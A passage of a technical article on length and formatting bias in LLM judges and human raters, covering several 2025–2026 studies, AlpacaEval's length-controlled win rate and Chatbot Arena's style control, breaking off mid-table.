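Much of this pattern fits the instruction standard. A question about a given text often has one short answer, and a summary is supposed to be short, but someone who asks for ideas usually wants several. A single figure for people's preferred length therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

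The choice of answers also matters. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues collected human preferences on pairs of answers from one small model. The answers averaged only 278 characters, and at that length an extra sentence often supplies a missing step or reason. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so greater length was unlikely to be a sign of a weaker model. People may therefore choose the longer answer because it is more complete, even if they have no preference for length itself.

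HREF's even split between answers longer and shorter than the baseline's balances their number, but not their quality. Leaving ties aside, the share of pairs in which the shorter answer wins is

½ × (chance that the baseline beats a longer answer) + ½ × (chance that a shorter answer beats the baseline)

Suppose the baseline is compared with longer answers in half the pairs and shorter ones in the other half, and it beats the longer answers 70% of the time and the shorter ones 60% of the time. The shorter answer then wins in ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.40 = 55% of pairs. People might dislike the extra length, but the models that write more than the baseline might also be weaker models that ramble, and their long answers might lose because they are bad.

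The sampling could strengthen this effect, because models that write unusually long answers would appear more often than in a simple random sample. Each instruction needed two answers longer than the baseline's, so if only three of the 32 models wrote more than the baseline, Lyu and colleagues would still have included two of those three.

The raters may also have worked at different speeds. HREF's raters spent about three minutes on each pair, while AlpacaFarm's guidelines estimated that a comparison would usually take no more than a minute. Somebody reading quickly may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The instructions could have contributed too. AlpacaFarm's guidelines called repetitive answers unnatural, while HREF's prompt for its judges, which Lyu and colleagues adapted from their human guidelines, called verbose answers unnatural.

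So the 62% and the 53.2% do not contradict each other, and neither measures people's preference for length alone. To measure that, people would have to compare versions of the same answer that differ only in length. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewrites come closer to this. On average, the models they tested preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. This is slightly below the 62% for AlpacaFarm's human raters, but the two figures come from different pairs of answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the models were unbiased. When language models acted as judges of the rewrites, they differed most from people on length and vagueness.

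## How strongly judges favour longer answers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree sharply about the size of length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of 21 judges. Soumik tested five of the same judges and found that at least two clearly preferred the longer of two supposedly equivalent answers. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measures the bias and which answers it uses.

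### A correlation close to zero

Norman and colleagues showed the judges 2,391 pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions, each with a human verdict. They measured length bias as the Pearson correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.0103, and lowest for MiniMax M2.7, at 0.0004.

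In the simplest case, every pair has the same gap in length, the longer answer comes first half the time, and the judge never calls a tie. If the judge then chooses the longer answer with probability p,

correlation = 2p − 1

A judge that chooses the longer answer 60% of the time would have a correlation of 0.2. GPT-4o-mini's correlation of 0.0103 would mean it chose the longer answer 50.5% of the time.

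Even a judge without length bias should show some correlation with length if longer answers tend to be better. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A judge that matches them 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to length, would choose the longer answer in 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 57% of pairs, which gives a correlation of 0.14. Norman and colleagues report that their judges matched clear human preferences 79% to 85% of the time, but they do not report how the human votes correlate with length. Without that figure, a correlation near zero is hard to interpret.

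There may also be a problem with the calculation. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so the sign of the length difference has to change when the answers swap places. Suppose answer X has 300 words, answer Y has 100, and the judge always chooses the longer one:

| Order | Verdict | First answer's length minus second's | X's length minus Y's |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | First (+1) | +200 | +200 |
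| Y, then X | Second (−1) | −200 | +200 |

Using the third column gives a correlation of 1 over many such pairs. Using the fourth gives a correlation of 0, even though length determines every verdict, because the two orders cancel out. Norman and colleagues do not say which calculation they used.

The 21 judges' correlations are closer to zero than expected from chance alone. With 2,391 pairs, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation about 1/√2391, or 0.02, away from zero, and all 21 judges were within roughly half that distance. The judges saw the same answers, so their correlations are not independent, but cancellation would explain why they are all so close to zero.

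Norman and colleagues recommend giving length bias less attention when testing judges with standard pairwise prompts, though they do not claim it has disappeared. They plan to release every verdict, which would let others repeat the calculation. For now, their result is weak evidence that the bias has become small.

### Adding words without adding facts

Soumik's expansion pairs test length more directly, because the longer answer is supposed to contain no new facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 50 pairs, with ten questions each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. The score is

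score = share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer answer − share where it prefers the shorter one

If a judge chooses the longer answer in 36 pairs and the shorter one in 14, its length score is 0.72 − 0.28 = +0.44. The table shows length scores with three prompts. The first is minimal, the second requires step-by-step reasoning, and the third also requires grades for five qualities, including completeness and depth of reasoning. With the third prompt, the program presents the two answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. The last column gives a similar score for formatting.

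| Judge | Length, minimal prompt | Length, with reasoning | Length, with reasoning and criteria | Formatting, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, chance can easily move a length score by about 0.25 in either direction. The scores of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too high to be due to chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's is borderline. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 is a difference of six pairs, so it does not show that Claude prefers short answers.

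The prompt can affect length preference as much as the choice of judge does. GPT-4o showed no clear preference until it had to reason first, which raised its score to +0.26. With the third prompt, all five judges had positive scores. That prompt also raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, so a prompt can make a judge more accurate overall while increasing its preference for longer answers.

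The results of Soumik's study also depend heavily on how the verdicts are coded. An earlier analysis treated the first answer as the longer one in every pair, which was wrong for the 16 pairs whose expansions came out short. The corrected analysis uses the actual lengths, but the paper still includes a sentence saying that all five judges preferred the shorter answers.

Llama 3.3 70B strongly favours longer answers but does not always choose them. In the truncation pairs, where the longer answer is the complete one, Llama failed to choose it in 3 of 25 cases. The other four judges made at most one mistake each.

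### Formatting can matter more than length

The formatting scores come from 50 further pairs, each with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. Soumik showed the judges each pair in both orders. Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama 3.3 70B.

The preference for Markdown depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Markdown version every time on mathematics and reasoning questions. On creative writing, their scores fell to +0.25 and 0 respectively, and GPT-4o preferred plain prose, with a score of −0.45. Lists and headings can make a technical explanation easier to follow, so part of the preference may be justified.

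To find out whether people share the judges' preference for Markdown, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. Together they preferred Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

This is a very small check. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and one of them had designed the experiment. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so Llama's preference is only slightly outside the plausible human range. The gap for the Gemini models is much harder to attribute to chance.

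People did not similarly check the length pairs, so the length scores depend on the assumption that the expanded answers were no better than the originals. The formatting result also complicates studies of ordinary answers, because if the longer answers contain more lists and headings, a judge may appear to favor length when it is partly responding to layout.

### When answers also differ in accuracy

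Real answers usually differ in quality as well as length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, built answers in which they controlled both. Every answer responds to a request for an accurate and informative overview of the Moon, and the procedure for each set of answers is as follows:

1. Build 30 answers of six statements each, drawn from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones. An answer's quality is its number of true statements minus its number of false ones.
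2. Make exactly five of the answers fully correct.
3. Leave about half of the answers terse. In the others, add a clause to every statement that sounds authoritative but contains no information.
4. Distribute these clauses so that elaboration has almost no correlation with quality.
5. Ask the judge which of two answers is "more accurate and complete", for every pair in both orders. This makes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons.

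The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that adds a fixed bonus to the strength of every elaborated answer. Ignoring position bias, a bonus of 1 means that an elaborated answer beats an equally good unelaborated one with probability σ(1), or 73%. Comparisons alone cannot separate this bonus from real quality, so the estimate relies on elaboration and quality having been almost unrelated in these answers.

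The table gives the bonus for each of the 15 judges and the win probability it implies. The fourth column shows how many of the five correct answers ranked in the top five without any correction for elaboration.

| Judge | Elaboration bonus | Implied chance that the elaborated answer wins (%) | Correct answers in the top five (%) | Sets of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 | 86 | 50 | 10 |
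| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | +1.45 | 81 | 64 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 79 | 60 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 | 73 | 80 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 73 | 56 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | +0.63 | 65 | 100 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 61 | 100 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | +0.44 | 61 | 100 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.38 | 59 | 100 | 3 |
| Phi-4 | +0.34 | 58 | 86 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.22 | 55 | 100 | 1 |
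| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 53 | 100 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 51 | 100 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 38 | 93 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −0.98 | 27 | 12 | 5 |

The five judges with the largest bonuses are all cheap models, and each ranked some elaborated but less accurate answers above fully correct ones. The stronger judges mostly had small positive bonuses and ranked all five correct answers at the top. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B preferred the terse answers, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was so inaccurate that its preferences have little practical relevance.

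The evidence for the strongest judges is limited, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged only one set of answers. The main table covers a single topic, although Llama-3.1-8B had a bonus of +1.74 on a second topic, Python and algorithms. The judges' task was also unusually clear, because the false statements were plainly false and the prompt asked about accuracy.

In a separate test on pairs of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer over the shorter one, and Markdown over plain text, 100% of the time. But it marked answers down when the extra length was obvious filler. This fits Hu and colleagues' results, in which answers won when they added relevant detail and lost when they added repetition or irrelevant anecdotes.

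The 100% in this test and the 73% in the table describe the same judge. When two answers are otherwise equal, even a slight preference for length can decide every pair, as long as the judge applies it consistently. When the answers also differ in accuracy, the same preference often makes no difference. The share of pairs that the longer answer wins therefore shows how often length decided the outcome in a particular set of answers, not how large a mistake the judge would overlook in a longer answer.

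### Giving every summary the same length

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports a different kind of test, in which four judges compared four models' summaries of *Guardian* science articles. Among first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs, and the winner was on average 13 to 14 words longer than the loser. The correlation between length difference and verdict was 0.25, much higher than any that Norman and colleagues found.

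The researchers then made the models rewrite their summaries until they were nearly the same length. The target was 10% of the article's length, and the loop worked like this:

1. A program counts the words in the draft. If the number is within 10% of the target, the program accepts the draft.
2. Otherwise, the program tells the model how long the draft is, what the target is and how many words it is over or under. It gives no advice about content. The model writes a new version.
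3. After five failed drafts, the program starts a new conversation and asks for only 80% of the target length. In later restarts it asks for 60%. It still checks every draft against the original target.
4. After 100 drafts, the program stops and keeps the one closest to the target.

For an article of 1,000 words, the target is 100 words and the program accepts summaries of 90 to 110. GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts were typically 23% of the requested length, so the program might receive 23 words and send a message that the model can add 77. GPT-OSS-120b needed 1.4 drafts on average and GLM-4.5-Air needed 5.1. Only 4 of the 800 summaries reached the limit of 100 drafts, and all four were within 17% of the target.

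With the rewritten summaries, the longer summary won about 57% of pairs, and the winner was only about one word longer on average. The rate for individual judges ranged from 54.7% to 59.1%.

The drop from 74% to 57% does not measure bias directly, because the loop changed the summaries' content along with their length. When a model expanded a 23-word draft to 100 words, it probably added important facts. Most of the first drafts were too short, so the longer summary was often closer to what the prompt had asked for and could cover more of the article. A fair judge could therefore also have preferred the longer first drafts.

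The remaining 57% is also hard to attribute to length. In the example above, two accepted summaries of the same article can still differ by up to 20 words, but a model that usually writes near the upper limit may also write better summaries. A large part of the judges' preference disappears when summaries have similar lengths, but without human raters, the experiment cannot show how much of that preference was unjustified.

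### Comparing judges with people

Xu, Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs for which people have established the better answer. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 55% of LLMBar's natural pairs, and the longer answer was better in 56%. It agreed with the human labels on 94% of these pairs. So GPT-4o-mini showed no excess preference for length on ordinary pairs, even though it had always chosen the elaborated version when two answers were equally good.

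LLMBar also has adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. In one group, the longer answer was better in only 13% of cases, but GPT-4o-mini chose it 40% of the time. Xu, Zeng and colleagues regard this as length bias, but ordinary mistakes could produce a similar figure. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on only 58% of these pairs. If its mistakes had nothing to do with length, it would choose the longer answer in about

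0.13 × 0.58 + 0.87 × 0.42 = 44%

of cases. Nearly all the wrong answers in this group are long, so almost any mistake looks like a preference for length.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, had people and three language models judge spoken conversations with ten speech models, along with recordings of human speakers. They report that the model judges agreed with people when one answer was clearly better or the criteria were explicit, but also showed length and position bias. People ranked the human speakers fifth of the eleven competitors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked them ninth, GPT-4o Realtime tenth and Qwen-Omni-Turbo last.

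Length bias could contribute to this difference if the human speakers gave shorter answers, but the judges may also have responded to the voices or the recording quality. Du and colleagues found that speech models often lengthened their answers to regain coherence over several turns. A judge that favours length would score these longer answers higher even when listeners find them tiresome.

### Differences between judge families

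Judges from the same developer can differ widely in length bias. In the Moon experiment, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred terse answers, Claude Opus 4.8 had almost no preference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred elaborated ones. Among OpenAI's models, the bonus fell from +0.98 for GPT-4o-mini to +0.38 for GPT-4.1 and +0.14 for GPT-5.1. The drop may reflect the models' greater ability, but the three also differ in size and age.

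A judge's ability does not fully explain how strongly it favours longer answers. Phi-4, a fairly small open model, had a smaller bonus than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much smaller bonus than the cheaper Flash-Lite in the Moon experiment, but a higher score than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash in Soumik's expansion pairs. Each experiment included one of Meta's Llama models, and both models strongly favoured longer answers.

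The correlations from MT-Bench do not match these differences. Of Soumik's five judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had the lowest length scores with the minimal prompt but the highest correlations. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest length score and one of the lowest correlations. The differences between the correlations are probably too small to be meaningful, but they do not support the ranking of judges in the other studies.

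### What the measurements support together

The table shows the results of the five studies. They are in different units, so a larger number does not always mean a stronger bias.

| Study | Measure | Judges | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Correlation between length difference and verdict | 21 | 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench | 0.0004 to 0.0103 |
| Soumik | Share preferring the longer answer minus share preferring the shorter | 5 | 50 pairs of original and expanded answers | −0.12 to +0.44 |
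| Xu, Zeng and colleagues | Bonus for elaboration in a Bradley–Terry model | 15 | Answers about the Moon with controlled accuracy | −0.98 to +1.78 |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* | Share of decided pairs that the longer summary wins | 4 | Summaries of 200 science articles | 74%, and 57% at similar lengths |
| Du and colleagues | Comparison with human raters | 3 | Spoken conversations | Length bias, with lower ranks for human speakers |

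Two of the studies show that some judges strongly prefer elaboration even when it adds no facts. This preference was strongest in several cheap judges and usually weaker in more capable ones. The MT-Bench correlations do not overturn this finding, because a cancellation error could have produced them. It is also hard to estimate the size of the bias from the summaries, because the longer drafts were often more complete.

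The same judge can give longer answers very different win rates, depending on which answers it compares. Suppose two models give equally good answers to 40% of instructions, and each gives the better answer to half of the rest. If the judge picks the better answer when there is one and the longer answer otherwise, a model that always writes more will win 40% + 30% = 70% of the comparisons. If the answers are equally good for only 10% of instructions, that model will win 10% + 45% = 55%.

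Length bias is therefore likely to matter most when two models are close in quality, such as two versions of the same model. An evaluator who tests a judge only on pairs with a clear winner could miss it. Testing the judge on pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content would reveal the bias. Comparing its choices with human votes on a sample of the benchmark's own answers would show how often the bias changes the result.

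## The length-controlled win rate

In spring 2024, Dubois and colleagues added a correction for length to AlpacaEval. The length-controlled win rate estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The program calculates it from verdicts the judge has already given, so it requires no new answers or judgments. *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark's documentation, includes a command that applies the correction to old results.

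The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would beat the baseline if their answers were the same length. An evaluator could ask every model to rewrite its answers to the baseline's length, but rewriting also changes the content, as happened with the summaries of *Guardian* articles. Dubois and colleagues instead use the fact that a model already writes more than the baseline on some instructions and less on others. If it does better where it writes more, a regression can estimate how much of its win rate is associated with length and remove that part.

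The idea comes from causal inference. The choice of model affects the length of the answer, and the length affects the verdict, so length is a "mediator" between model and verdict. The corrected score is meant to isolate the model's direct effect, which is its effect on the verdict through anything other than length. This includes the effect of correctness, but also of tone, lists and anything else the judge likes. Critics doubt that length can be separated from quality this cleanly.

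### The three terms of the regression

Dubois and colleagues use a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and turns the sum into a probability with the logistic function σ:

predicted preference = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the terms are

model term = θ(m) − θ(b)

length term = φ × tanh(d / s)

instruction term = (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) × γ(x)

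The model term is a difference in strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If it were the only term, the prediction would be the same for every instruction.

In the length term, d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference. The ratio d / s is therefore the difference in standard deviations, and it is zero when the two answers are equally long. The function tanh then compresses this ratio to between −1 and 1. It is 0.46 at half a standard deviation, 0.76 at one, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three, so increasing the difference from two standard deviations to three adds almost nothing. The coefficient φ describes how strongly the verdicts depend on length, and each tested model has its own.

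In the instruction term, γ(x) describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the factor in front of it describes how closely the tested model's results follow that difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo might be much harder to beat on coding than on recipes. Accounting for instruction difficulty removes variation that would make the other estimates less precise, even though difficulty is not part of length bias.

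### From the terms to a score

Suppose a tested model has a model term of −0.5 and a length coefficient of 0.8. On one instruction, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and the predicted preference is

σ(−0.5 + 0.61) = σ(0.11) = 53%

Setting the length difference to zero removes the length term and leaves σ(−0.5) = 38%. The regression predicts that the judge would slightly prefer the model's longer answer, but would prefer the baseline's answer if both were the same length.

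The table adds two more instructions for the same model.

| Length difference (standard deviations) | Length term | Instruction term | Prediction (%) | Prediction without the length term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.61 | 0 | 53 | 38 |
| +2 | +0.77 | +0.6 | 70 | 52 |
| −0.5 | −0.37 | −0.4 | 22 | 29 |
| Average | | | 48 | 40 |

The length-controlled win rate is the average of the last column, which is 40% here. On the third instruction, the correction raises the prediction because the model's answer was shorter than the baseline's. A model that usually writes less than GPT-4 Turbo can therefore gain from the correction. It raised the win rate of GPT-4's June 2023 version from 15.8% to 30.2%.

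The length-controlled win rate is the average of the regression's predictions with the length term removed. The judge's verdicts affect it only through the regression's coefficients. With the length term included, the average prediction should be close to the raw win rate, so the gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates mostly shows how much the regression attributes to length.

### Estimating the coefficients

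The fitting works in stages:

1. Collect the judge's preference for every model on the leaderboard and every instruction. With 128 models and 805 instructions, this makes 103,040 preferences.
2. Fit one regression to all the models together, with the factor in front of γ(x) fixed at 1. Keep only the 805 estimates of instruction difficulty.
3. For each model separately, fit its model term, its length coefficient and its factor for instruction difficulty to its own 805 preferences.
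4. Drop the length term, predict the preference for each instruction, and average the predictions.

"Fitting" means searching for the coefficients that bring the predictions closest to the judge's preferences. The program measures the distance with the cross-entropy. If the judge's preference is p and the prediction is q, the cross-entropy is

−(p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q))

For a preference of 0.8, the loss is 0.50 if the prediction is 0.8, 0.69 if it is 0.5 and 1.33 if it is 0.2. To avoid fitting noise in the data, Dubois and colleagues also penalize large coefficients and use cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression to four fifths of the data and checks it on the remaining fifth.

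The leaderboard would have 3 × 128 + 805 = 1,189 coefficients, far fewer than the number of preferences. But each model's length coefficient depends only on that model's 805 comparisons.

Each model is fitted separately with its own three coefficients, so adding a new model does not change published scores. To keep those scores stable, Dubois and colleagues also do not re-estimate the instruction difficulties when a model is added, although they acknowledge that doing so would improve the estimates. The difficulties therefore reflect the models that were on the leaderboard in early 2024.

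### Why the result is still a win rate

Dubois and colleagues chose the form of the regression to keep two properties of the raw win rate: a model scores 50% against itself, and two models' scores against each other add up to 100%.

When a model is compared with itself, the strengths and lengths are equal and the instruction factors cancel out. Every term is zero, so the win rate is σ(0) = 50%.

Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term. The length term changes sign because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the predicted preferences for the two models always add up to 100%. In the first example above, the model's predicted preference is 53% and the baseline's is 47%. Without the length term, they are 38% and 62%.

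A cruder correction can lose these properties. For example, dividing a 90% win rate by 0.8 to reward brevity would give 112.5%, which is above the maximum of 100%.

### Asking a model to write more or less

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran each of several models with three prompts. One left the model to answer as usual, one told it to give as much detail as possible, and one told it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. A score that is hard to game should change little across the three prompts, because the model is the same each time.

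| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Usual: raw | Usual: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
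| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The correction narrows GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10 and almost eliminates Mixtral's. It has less effect on the other models. The range for GPT-4's June 2023 version falls only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grows from 5.4 to 6.2.

Points are a poor measure here, because scores near zero have little room to move and the correction raises most of these scores. In log-odds, the ranges for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo shrink by 33% to 42%, while Alpaca's still grows slightly. Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to the score, falls from about 25% to 10%. The documentation gives roughly 21% and 6%. Either way, the correction removes much but not all of the effect of these prompts.

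Some of the remaining effect may be deserved, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful and should score lower for it. But the prompt can still change how two models compare. On the raw score, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 are practically level when both answer as usual, and Claude leads by almost nine points when asked for detail. With length control, GPT-4 leads by five points when both answer as usual, and Claude catches up when asked for detail.

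### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues also checked whether the correction brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, because even a score that ignored the answers would be impossible to game with length. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which corresponds to a fall in the typical difference from about 3.8 places to about 2.2.

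The improvement had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 38 models, the evidence is suggestive but not quite enough to rule out luck. MT-Bench, which has 34 models in common with Arena, had a lower correlation with it than length-controlled AlpacaEval did (p = 0.06).

Arena's ranking did not yet correct for style, so it still reflected any preference voters had for longer answers. If their preference had been as strong as the judge's, removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval would probably have made the two rankings less alike. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored length more than Arena's voters did, at least in ways that affected the ranking.

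The 38 models ranged from weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Among 20 leading models, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena's English ranking.

### Truncated answers

The correction creates a new way to cheat. Suppose a model beats the baseline on 40 of 805 instructions, with answers about as long as the baseline's. Its developer cuts all the other answers to a few characters, and they all lose. The raw win rate is 5%, but every answer of normal length wins and every very short one loses, so the regression can attribute all the losses to length. It then predicts that the model would win almost every time if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

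Dubois and colleagues tried a similar manipulation by truncating answers from GPT-4. These answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a plain version of the length correction raised it to 25.9%.

They therefore added regularization, a penalty that grows with the size of the length coefficient φ. The regression can explain the losses with either a large φ or a low model term. Because the penalty discourages a large φ, the regression attributes poor performance to the model first and uses length only for what remains. This lowered the score of the truncated answers to 12.2%. The penalty is weak enough that it did not noticeably change the scores of ordinary models.

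Even with the penalty, truncation adds 8.5 points to the raw score. However, this attack would not have helped GPT-4, whose versions on the leaderboard had length-controlled win rates of at least 30% with full answers. The truncated answers scored lower than that even without the penalty. The test shows that the regression can wrongly attribute the effect of poor quality to short length, but not that a developer could benefit from this error.

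### Two simpler corrections

Users of AlpacaEval had proposed other corrections, and Dubois and colleagues compared two of them with their own.

The length-balanced win rate divides the instructions into those where the tested model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less. It then averages the two groups' win rates with equal weight. Suppose a model writes more on 700 instructions and wins 60% of them, and writes less on 105 and wins 30%. Its raw win rate is 56%, but its length-balanced win rate is 45%.

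This is easy to understand, but it becomes unstable when one group is small. If the model wrote less than the baseline on only ten instructions, changing one of those ten verdicts would move the final score by five points. Someone can cheat by making sure the few answers in the small group are all good.

The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a number that grows with the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several versions and got the best results with a logistic function of that average. The method treats all instructions alike, so it does not account for a model writing too much on some and too little on others.

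| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gain from truncation (points) | Variation across the three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 0 | 26% |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 8.5 | 10% |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 3.6 | 15% |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 40.8 | 15% |

The length-balanced score is worse than the length-controlled one on every test. The choice between the length-controlled score and simple division is less obvious, since division does nearly as well and resists truncation better. Dubois and colleagues preferred the length-controlled regression partly because its result is still a win rate and because it estimates a clearly defined quantity. It is also easy to extend, for example by adding a term for lists if an evaluator suspects that the judge favors them.

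### Style control for human votes

The group behind Chatbot Arena made that extension in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applies it to human votes instead of a judge's verdicts, because users had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The method adds four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model: their length in tokens and their numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

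σ(strength of A − strength of B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

Each z compares the two answers on one feature, and each c is the weight of that feature. Before a final normalization, which puts the features on comparable scales, the comparison is

z = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20 / 60, or about 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but readers will hardly notice the difference in the first pair, while in the second one answer is twice as long as the other. AlpacaEval's length term would give a tested model the same adjustment in both cases.

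AlpacaEval also estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas style control uses the same weights for all models. Shared weights are harder for a single developer to manipulate because they depend on everyone's votes, but using them means assuming that voters reward extra length equally whichever model wrote the answer.

LMSYS fitted the weights with all four features, with formatting only and with length only:

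| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

With all four features in the regression, an answer that leads by one unit of normalized length has a σ(0.249) = 56% chance of beating an equally strong model's answer. A lead of one unit in lists gives only 51%. These advantages equal about 43 and 5 Elo points. Lists look more important when length is left out of the regression, presumably because long answers tend to contain more of them.

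The correction changed the overall ranking considerably:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

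Formatting moved Claude 3 Opus more than length did, even though length has by far the largest weight. A feature's effect on a model depends on both its weight and how unusual the model's style is. Many models also had nearly equal scores, so a few Elo points could move one several places.

These weights do not measure bias, because the regression cannot separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its quality. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The group said it planned randomized trials to determine how much of the effect is due to length.

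### Style control for a judge

Li and colleagues brought the method back to automatic evaluation by adding the same kinds of features to Arena-Hard. They tested it by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More Markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
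| No instruction about style | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| No Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the score by nine points without style control, but the ordinary version scored highest once style control was applied. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot game the corrected score by changing length or formatting.

Style control may also overcorrect. Asking for more Markdown raised the uncorrected score by only 0.4 points, but style control put that version almost seven points below the ordinary one. The shared weights may explain this. Removing all Markdown lowers Llama's score by seven points, so some formatting clearly helps, but adding more than usual does not. A regression that assumes a steady reward for Markdown will therefore subtract points that the extra Markdown did not add.

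Style control also changed the top of Arena-Hard's leaderboard, as the November 2024 results on Ecosyste.ms show:

| Model | Average tokens | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1,399 | 92.0 (1st) | 79.3 (4th) |
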